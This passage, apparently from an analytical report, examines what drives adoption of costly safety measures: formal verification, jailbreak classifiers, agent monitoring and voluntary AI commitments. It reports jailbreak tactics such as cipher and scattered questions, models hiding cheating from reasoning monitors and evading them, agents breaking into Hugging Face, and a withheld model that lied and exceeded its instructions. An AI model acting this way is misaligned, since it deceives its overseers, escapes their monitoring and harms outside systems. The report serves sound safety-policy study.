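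These obstacles are forms of overhead, so the surveys mostly support the cost explanation. But both surveys attracted people already interested in formal methods. A manager who has never considered proof, because no customer has asked for it, is unlikely to have answered.

### Cheap proof without a mandate

The standard example of how expensive proof can be is seL4, the small core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C, and the effort of verifying it as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. With 220 working days in a year, that is

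20 × 220 / 8,700 ≈ 0.5

or about half a day's work for each line of code. Some of the effort went into research and tools that later projects could reuse. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified seL4, estimated in 2014 that it had cost less than $400 per line. They compared this with an industry figure of about $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of Common Criteria. If they are right, proof was already cheaper than some of the certification that companies were paying for.

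In October 2026 the cost fell much further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the start-up Theorem in which the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests whether programs crash by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of the test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, while ordinary testing can try only some inputs.

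The proofs are much narrower than the seL4 proof, which shows that the system meets its specification. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The proofs also apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor, while most phones and PCs use other processors. The project therefore shows that one useful kind of proof has become far cheaper, but not that Claude could verify another seL4 at the same price.

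The overhead of proof has fallen sharply, but no regulator requires proofs for ordinary libraries and no standards body has made them an expected practice. This is a rare opportunity to test the cost explanation. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream by making it vastly cheaper. He also argued that AI would increase the need for it, because people would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than review the code themselves. If he is right, developers will adopt proofs without waiting for institutional endorsement.

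The number of libraries with proofs won't settle the question, because Anthropic and Theorem did the original work, and accepting a free proof doesn't show that a volunteer would pay for one. But a proof applies to a particular version of a program, so someone has to update it when the code changes. A better measure is how many maintainers keep their proofs current and reject changes that break them. Google could also make proofs a default part of OSS-Fuzz, and hundreds of projects would then adopt them because of one company's decision.

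Cheap proofs may also go unused. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor recommends that projects to verify widely used code include concrete plans for getting people to adopt the result. If maintainers let free proofs go out of date, cost can't be the only reason they had no proofs before, although they might lack the time or skill to maintain them.

Aircraft companies already have to pay for verification. If proofs were cheap, a company could use them under DO-333 to replace some of its tests and save money at once, whereas the maintainer of an ordinary library would be taking on extra work. If proof spreads quickly in aviation but hardly at all among ordinary libraries, that would suggest that low cost helps companies choose how to meet a verification requirement but isn't enough to make developers adopt proof when they have no such requirement.

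## Filters and monitors that AI labs adopted under their own safety policies

Unlike flight software, which aviation authorities approve, AI models did not need a US regulator's approval before release in 2025. Anthropic still put a new filter on its most capable model that May, under a safety policy it had written itself. Three months earlier, it had announced that the filter raised the cost of running an earlier model by 23.7%. A version that cost about 3.5% as much to run followed in January 2026. The order of events suggests that the policy mattered more than the cost, but Anthropic has never published the filter's cost at first deployment.

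### How the filter works

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, for instance by framing the request as role-play or writing it in cipher. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice would need reliable answers about most of them.

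In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) protected a language model with two classifiers, smaller language models trained only to recognise dangerous text. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set limit. Users can therefore start reading before the check is complete.

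The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. The researchers had a language model write examples of both kinds, translated some, rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by paid volunteers but refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation to be practical. An improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation than the unprotected model and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations. That increase, 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

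### The decision to deploy it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard applies once a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. Anthropic applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model was that capable. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company couldn't rule out that capability and wanted practice with the safeguards before they became necessary.

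The classifiers were central to the standard. At launch they covered only biological weapons, and vetted users could get exemptions. Both limits reduced the number of legitimate requests the classifiers blocked, but probably not the computation they required, since the system still had to check nearly every prompt. Anthropic said only that it expected the classifiers to add a "moderate" amount of computation. It also ran slower monitors that examined conversations afterwards.

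Anthropic announced the improved filter in early February, but later that month it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet without ASL-3 protections because it judged the model to be well below the threshold. In May it released two models on the same day and gave the new protections to Claude Opus 4 but not to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The company had the same filter available for both, so the choice seems to have depended on how dangerous it judged each model to be.

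However, the cost explanation predicts the same choice, because a filter of fixed size would have added proportionally less to the cost of Opus, the larger model, than to the cost of Sonnet.

### What the filter cost on Opus 4

An outside estimate published soon after the launch used the prices that Anthropic charged developers. It took the overhead on the earlier Sonnet model as about 20%. Opus 4 cost five times as much to use as that model, so the same filter would add

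20% / 5 = 4%

The published figure of 23.7% would give an overhead of 4.7%. But prices are an imperfect guide to running costs. If Opus 4 cost Anthropic only twice as much to run as Sonnet, the overhead would be 10%, which the same commentator considered plausible.

Figures that Anthropic released later imply a much higher number. According to Anthropic, the 2026 version of the filter would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Opus 4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put the cost of that version at 3.5% of the cost of the previous generation. The previous generation would then have added

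1% / 0.035 ≈ 29%

Neither publication gives this figure, and it depends heavily on rounding. If "roughly 1%" means anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, the overhead was between 14% and 43%. The older system in the comparison may also differ from the one Anthropic launched in May 2025.

An overhead of 4% would be below the 10% that software companies supposedly tolerate for memory defences, so Anthropic could have accepted it without anything raising its tolerance. An overhead of 29% would be almost three times that limit, and Anthropic would have accepted it before anyone had made the filter efficient and without a regulator requiring it.

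### The cheaper version

Attackers had learned to scatter a dangerous question across a piece of computer code, or to have the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. To counter this, Cunningham and his colleagues replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with one that checks both together. Attackers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often, but the filter needed 50% more computation.

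To reduce the cost, the researchers split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. The cheap one can afford to raise many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The total cost is

cost of the first stage + share passed on × cost of the second stage

In the initial design, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of conversations. If checking everything with the second stage costs 1, the total is

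1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

or 43% of the cost of using the expensive classifier throughout.

The final design replaces the first classifier with a probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the conversation is. For a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe passed 5.5% of conversations on to the next stage.

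| System | Computation, previous generation = 100 | Refusals of real traffic | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Prompt and answer checked together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The paper's main figure, a fortyfold saving in compute, comes from comparing the last row with the second. The saving over the previous generation is about 29-fold. Some of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, since updating the compute-heavy classifier cut its compute use to a third even without a first stage. The differences in security are also uncertain, because the last three rows are based on only two, five and one serious weaknesses.

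Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, as an 87% drop. Most of that improvement came before the new design, since the previous generation had already reached 0.073% in this comparison. The researchers measured the 0.05% rate by running the filter on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' 2025 paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* had already suggested that much lower overhead was possible. It gave the overhead as 25% for a large separate classifier, 4.25% for retraining only the main model's last layer for the task, and 0.1% for a probe. The last two figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' design secret. The retrained layer did slightly better than the separate classifier at recognising dangerous prompts, although nobody had yet tried to attack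 it directly.

### Policy or price

The two main papers differ on how much the original overhead mattered. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues wrote that a filter with 23.7% overhead could "maintain deployment viability". A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the same overhead had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Several people worked on both papers, including Jan Leike, who had once guessed that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Each description suited its paper, because the first presented a usable filter and the second presented an improvement on it.

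Anthropic's actions partly support each of them. It rejected the prototype as too expensive, deployed the improved filter on its largest model, and then kept engineers working to reduce the cost. In September 2025 it also released Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, although a filter adds relatively more overhead to a mid-sized model. By then it may have been using one of the intermediate designs. So the overhead affected which version of the filter Anthropic would use and probably how widely, while the policy affected when it started using the filter and on which model.

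Adoption under a company's own policy gives little support to the endorsement explanation, because such a policy isn't a statement by a recognised body. The policy also carried no outside penalty. The term in the adoption inequality that most likely changed is *b*, the firm's own benefit, which rises when a company comes to believe that its model could help somebody make a weapon.

For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic later set its cybersecurity classifiers to block more harmless requests than on earlier models so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The classifiers block a large share of requests that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as some searches for software flaws that other tools could already find. Anthropic's own policy may not be the only reason for the stricter settings. US export controls forced the company to withdraw the model for almost three weeks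 that summer, as Lawfare reported in October 2026, and the company explained the settings when it brought the model back.

### Biological filters at other labs

Three competitors introduced comparable protections within a few months of Opus 4. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it was. OpenAI's filter has two stages, like Anthropic's, but its first stage flags any conversation about biology, while Anthropic's flags signs of a jailbreak. A biology student's homework questions would therefore reach the second stage more often at OpenAI, though they would not necessarily be refused.

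Google added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August, after the model reached an early-warning level for weapons risks in Google's own framework. The same month, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described filters on Grok 4 for requests about biological and chemical weapons. The launch documents for these models don't give an overhead that could be compared with Anthropic's 23.7%.

Four labs made similar decisions within four months, possibly because an industry norm was spreading. Most of them had made public safety commitments to governments. Their models had also reached similar levels of ability at about the same time, so each lab could have come to the same conclusion independently. Labs could also have copied Anthropic, which had published its method in detail.

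A government body can also help a lab build a filter without endorsing or requiring it. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which knows what information is dangerous but can't reveal much of it, to develop a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. In a preliminary test on a few hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The agency made the safeguard possible rather than cheaper, because it supplied knowledge that a private company couldn't easily buy.

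### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training text so that the model never learns it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because users can delete a separate filter. Removing the material adds overhead only once, during development.

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtering of training data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might be dangerous and a small classifier to check them, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats and left their scores on unrelated tests about the same. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on dangerous texts. But they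 could still use dangerous information if somebody included it in a prompt, so filtering doesn't replace other safeguards.

In a smaller experiment that Anthropic published the same month, filtering reduced a model's accuracy on a test of weapons knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, with no significant harm to its other abilities.

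OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. It reused a filter it had built for GPT-4o, which made the overhead even smaller. Because the overhead was so small, the adoption of this safeguard can't reveal much about whether labs would tolerate expensive ones. The loss to legitimate biologists is harder to measure, since a test of general knowledge may not include the specialised questions they ask.

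### Monitoring AI agents at OpenAI

Many of OpenAI's models now work as agents, which run programs and use tools with little supervision. Monitoring them is a more expensive safeguard. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computation used by the monitored activity, with large differences between tasks.

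The system resembles Anthropic's. Cheap detectors check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious activity to progressively more expensive AI investigators. These investigators examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

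OpenAI already monitored its riskiest training runs and the use of its best models inside the company. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. In September it also began monitoring customers' work in which its new model, GPT-6 Astra, used tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

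OpenAI thus accepted an overhead that it had previously not thought worthwhile. The danger had now become real, as it had for the database owners who accepted the slow Meltdown patch. OpenAI gives no sign that the overhead of monitoring had fallen, and no standards body had just endorsed the practice. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI redesigned the monitoring as it expanded it. The break-in also exposed the company to lawsuits and regulation, so fear of a penalty may have contributed.

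The safeguards used computation and also delayed training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks may also slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

### The monitorability tax

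A monitor that examines a model's reasoning is useful only if the model writes down what it is really doing. In a paper from March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues found that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. They suggested that developers leave the reasoning alone and accept somewhat worse behaviour or performance, a loss that OpenAI researchers call the "monitorability tax".

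In December 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues gave the term a more measurable meaning. They found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, and that a small model that reasons at length can often match a larger model that reasons briefly. A developer could therefore deploy the small model and get the same ability with more readable reasoning, but would usually need more computation. With invented numbers, suppose that the small model costs a quarter as much per token and needs six times as many tokens. Each answer then costs

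6 × 1/4 = 1.5

times as much, and the monitorability tax is 50%.

It is unclear whether any lab has chosen a smaller model to keep its reasoning readable. OpenAI calls readable reasoning a core goal of its research, but its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention making that choice. The overview does report that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

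The 20% that OpenAI spends on monitoring covers checking the reasoning and doesn't include making it readable. A lab could fund the checks in full and still lose much of their value if it declined to make the reasoning readable. If OpenAI did decline, it may have had good reason, because it found Astra much less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules.

### A model that OpenAI withheld

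On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

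OpenAI gave up income by holding back a better model, and it risked losing customers to its rivals. This overhead cannot be expressed as a percentage of computation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, forbids releasing a highly capable model until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. But OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. They could have released the model, and no regulator is known to have told them not to.

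The sacrifice was smaller than it first appears, though. OpenAI already had a strong new product in GPT-6 Astra, launched that month, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so the delay was probably a month or two. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, and another incident after the Hugging Face break-in could have been very expensive. OpenAI might have made the same decision for commercial reasons even without a safety policy.

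### Policies that labs later loosened

AI labs can change their own safety policies. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Fortune (2025) also described criticism of a new clause, under which OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

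The clause puts the competitive penalty *k* from the adoption inequality into a written policy. Under it, the overhead OpenAI will tolerate depends partly on what its rivals accept. One safety argument for this is that a careful lab that falls behind may lose its influence over how others develop AI. But if every lab had such a clause, one careless competitor could give all of them a reason to lower their standards.

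In May 2025, days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also changed its policy to narrow the standard's security requirements, which are meant to prevent theft of the model's parameters. The standard no longer required protection against theft by some employees who already had access to the relevant systems. Guarding against one's own staff slows down everybody's work. The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the requirement to what it could meet at launch, although it may also have concluded that the original wording was unrealistic.

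Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it to pause training if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards in time. Time magazine reported that the company had dropped this promise and would now consider a delay only if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it made little sense for the company to make such commitments alone while competitors kept going.

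Anthropic kept its weapons filters, which by then added only about 1% to the cost of running a large model. It gave up the commitment with the largest potential burden, a pause in training that could have delayed it by months. The cost explanation predicts both choices. Anthropic's stated reason for giving up the commitment also fits Gan's model of the AI race, in which a lab would accept a long delay under a common rule but not alone.

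## AI safety practices endorsed by governments and industry bodies

Labs can loosen their own safety policies when a competitor pulls ahead, so a public promise to a government might bind them more firmly. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made the same eight promises to the White House, which set no penalty for breaking them. By the end of 2024, the average company had published evidence of keeping about half of its promises. The average was about one sixth for protecting models from theft, one of the more expensive promises. Export controls changed conduct more abruptly in June 2026, when the US government used them to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

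### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each quoting the original text. One question is whether the company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company, giving 480 answers each. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

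The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A "no" therefore means they found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise in private.

| Company | Share of the 30 questions answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
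| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Its members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The Forum's technical guidance may have helped, but its members are also large AI developers with big safety teams and a lot to report. Apple signed ten months after the last of the other companies, so it had less time to publish anything.

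Wang and her colleagues didn't score companies that had refused to sign the commitments, or the same companies before they signed, so their results can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. For example, all 16 companies described what their models can do, but the researchers attribute this to market forces, since a company that sells a model has to tell customers what it does.

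### Whether the expensive promises scored lower

The table combines whole commitments with a few single questions.

| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Describing a model's capabilities | 100% |
| Joining a forum for sharing safety information | 100% |
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Sharing information with other companies | 56% |
| Paying outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
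| Protecting model weights | 17% |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 13% |

A model's weights are its parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safety filters. Protecting them well is expensive, partly because it restricts what a lab's own researchers can do. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on all three questions about this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two questions, and Google and Amazon must have satisfied one each. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits these results, since 8 "yes" answers out of 48 make 17%.)

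Joining a forum, the practice at the top of the table, also fits the cost explanation. Membership probably costs little, and every company got credit because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Fewer than half showed that they used any forum to share information about risks.

But rewards for reporting flaws are fairly cheap, and half the companies scored zero on those too. The researchers found this surprising, because a company that offers rewards has good reason to advertise them. The low score for weight security may also have causes other than cost. Companies may keep their defences secret to avoid helping thieves. Several of the 11 mostly build on other companies' models, and Meta let anyone download the weights of its main model. The ranking therefore gives the cost explanation some support, but doesn't rule out other explanations.

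### Frameworks written after the Seoul summit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and a few more joined later. Each framework was to specify what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

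Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that 12 companies had published a frontier safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had written theirs before the summit, but most of the other companies published theirs afterwards, many close to the deadline. No government could punish a company for missing it. This is fairly good evidence that endorsement can get companies to produce a document.

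The researchers scored the commitments in each company's document against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
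|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards against the risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. The researchers acknowledge that aviation has had decades to develop its methods. Nobody yet knows how to do some of what they ask of AI companies. The peer ceiling is fairer in this respect because it includes only commitments that at least one company has already made. A typical company could triple its score by adopting the commitments its competitors have made.

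Governance has the largest gap, which a simple version of the cost explanation does not easily account for. Appointing an executive to oversee risk costs far less than running a filter on every conversation, yet the median score for having one was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. However, the main cost may be a delayed product launch rather than the salary. A company that expects an independent executive to cause such a delay may consider the appointment very expensive.

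The frameworks' wording also leaves companies free to decide later. Many use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause in development. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, although defining this was a central part of the Seoul promise. Under several, companies measure their risks against those of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own framework.

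This resembles symbolic adoption, but a company may have stronger safeguards than it commits to on paper, especially if lawyers have warned it not to promise too much. Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, so their results can't show how the companies behave.

### Experts who already agreed

Disagreement about good practice doesn't seem to explain the gap between promises and conduct. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices for labs trying to build artificial general intelligence, and 51 of the experts replied. Among respondents, 98% agreed at least somewhat that labs should test models for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit them, and use red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. On average, respondents from labs agreed with the proposals slightly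 more than the others did.

More than a year later, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered all the risks listed in the White House commitments, according to Wang and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because most of the 16 companies weren't trying to build artificial general intelligence. The survey also left out costs when it asked what labs should do, and a researcher who favours outside audits may not be the person who decides whether to delay a release for one.

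### What happens to a company that refuses

Governments have since tried several other instruments, with very different consequences for a company that doesn't cooperate.

| Instrument | What it asks for | What follows from refusal |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | a safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports | the company must prove in another way that it obeys the EU's AI Act |
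| California's SB 53 (in force January 2026) | a published framework and incident reports | fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| US testing framework (June 2026) | government access to new models before release | officially nothing |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | nothing |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents | nothing |

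The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the EU code is one accepted way to show compliance, much as following the DO-178C standard is for aircraft software. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

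Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is weak evidence of how much overhead it would tolerate, because the EU AI Act applies to Meta anyway. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, though under the Act's timetable the European Commission could impose them only from August 2026. It is hard to tell what the signatories changed, because most had already written a safety framework and much of what they send to the EU's AI Office is confidential.

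SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A single maximum fine is therefore less than

$1 million / $500 million = 0.2%

of a year's revenue, or one fifteenth of the European maximum. The law also lets California fine a company for violating its own framework, which gives the company a reason to write a vague one. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

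The law changed at least some company documentation. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with the law, separate from the voluntary policy that the company loosened two months later. A company that treats the two documents differently probably considers the possibility of enforcement, even when the fine is small.

### A voluntary framework backed by export controls

US policy changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. An executive order on 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release.

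*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes the terms of the finished framework, which officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August. The companies would accept rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider threats, and would receive protection for their intellectual property. A 30-day test could still be a significant burden in a market where a new model may lead for only a few months.

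The order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. But on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

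Both companies changed their releases quickly and at considerable cost, as the enforcement explanation predicts. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best products. OpenAI had only been asked to change its release, but it had just seen what could happen to a company in a dispute with the government. Because that example was still in view, any later participation in the voluntary framework can't be attributed to endorsement alone. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell what companies have done under it.

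The case shows that a government can make a lab delay or withdraw a model. It is weaker evidence that a government can make a lab strengthen its safeguards. The best example of that is Anthropic setting its cybersecurity filters more strictly when it brought its model back.

### The Accord and the Paris Call

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence returned to promises. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of protection:

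- controls on models during training and use, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The second and fourth layers are the kind of governance that Stelling and her colleagues found missing from most frameworks a year earlier. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast labs develop AI. The Accord does mention that laws might eventually follow, which could give companies a reason to comply early. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei,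 Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the Accord was only "a start".

Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that month that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed but Google and Meta had not. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects.

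Google and Meta signed the American document but not the French Call, although neither document carries a formal penalty. The texts differ, so the companies may have objected to something in the Call. But the White House had shown in June that it could take a model off the market, which may make its requests harder to decline than the French government's.

### Evaluators with desks at the labs

Outside evaluation, the third layer of the Accord, has led to visible changes at two labs. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside labs with the same access as employees. Apollo was hoping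 to do this work itself, but its argument doesn't depend on who does it.

The overhead of working with evaluators is hard to measure. It includes employees' time, the risk that trade secrets leak, and the risk that the evaluators publish something embarrassing. Neither lab is known to have estimated it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February–March | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI give METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their best internal models |
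| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 September | Amodei promises outside evaluators permanent access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises the same |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR staff have employee-like access |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four organisations |

The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which says the access included the models' raw chains of thought. So the labs had already accepted a more limited version of the practice.

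Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but the company can require them to remove sensitive details.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

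Anthropic let METR disagree with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but concludes that the models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had wanted only the appearance of an audit, it would have had reason to block that conclusion.

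OpenAI's version of embedded assessment is narrower and involves four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire studies what happens inside models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

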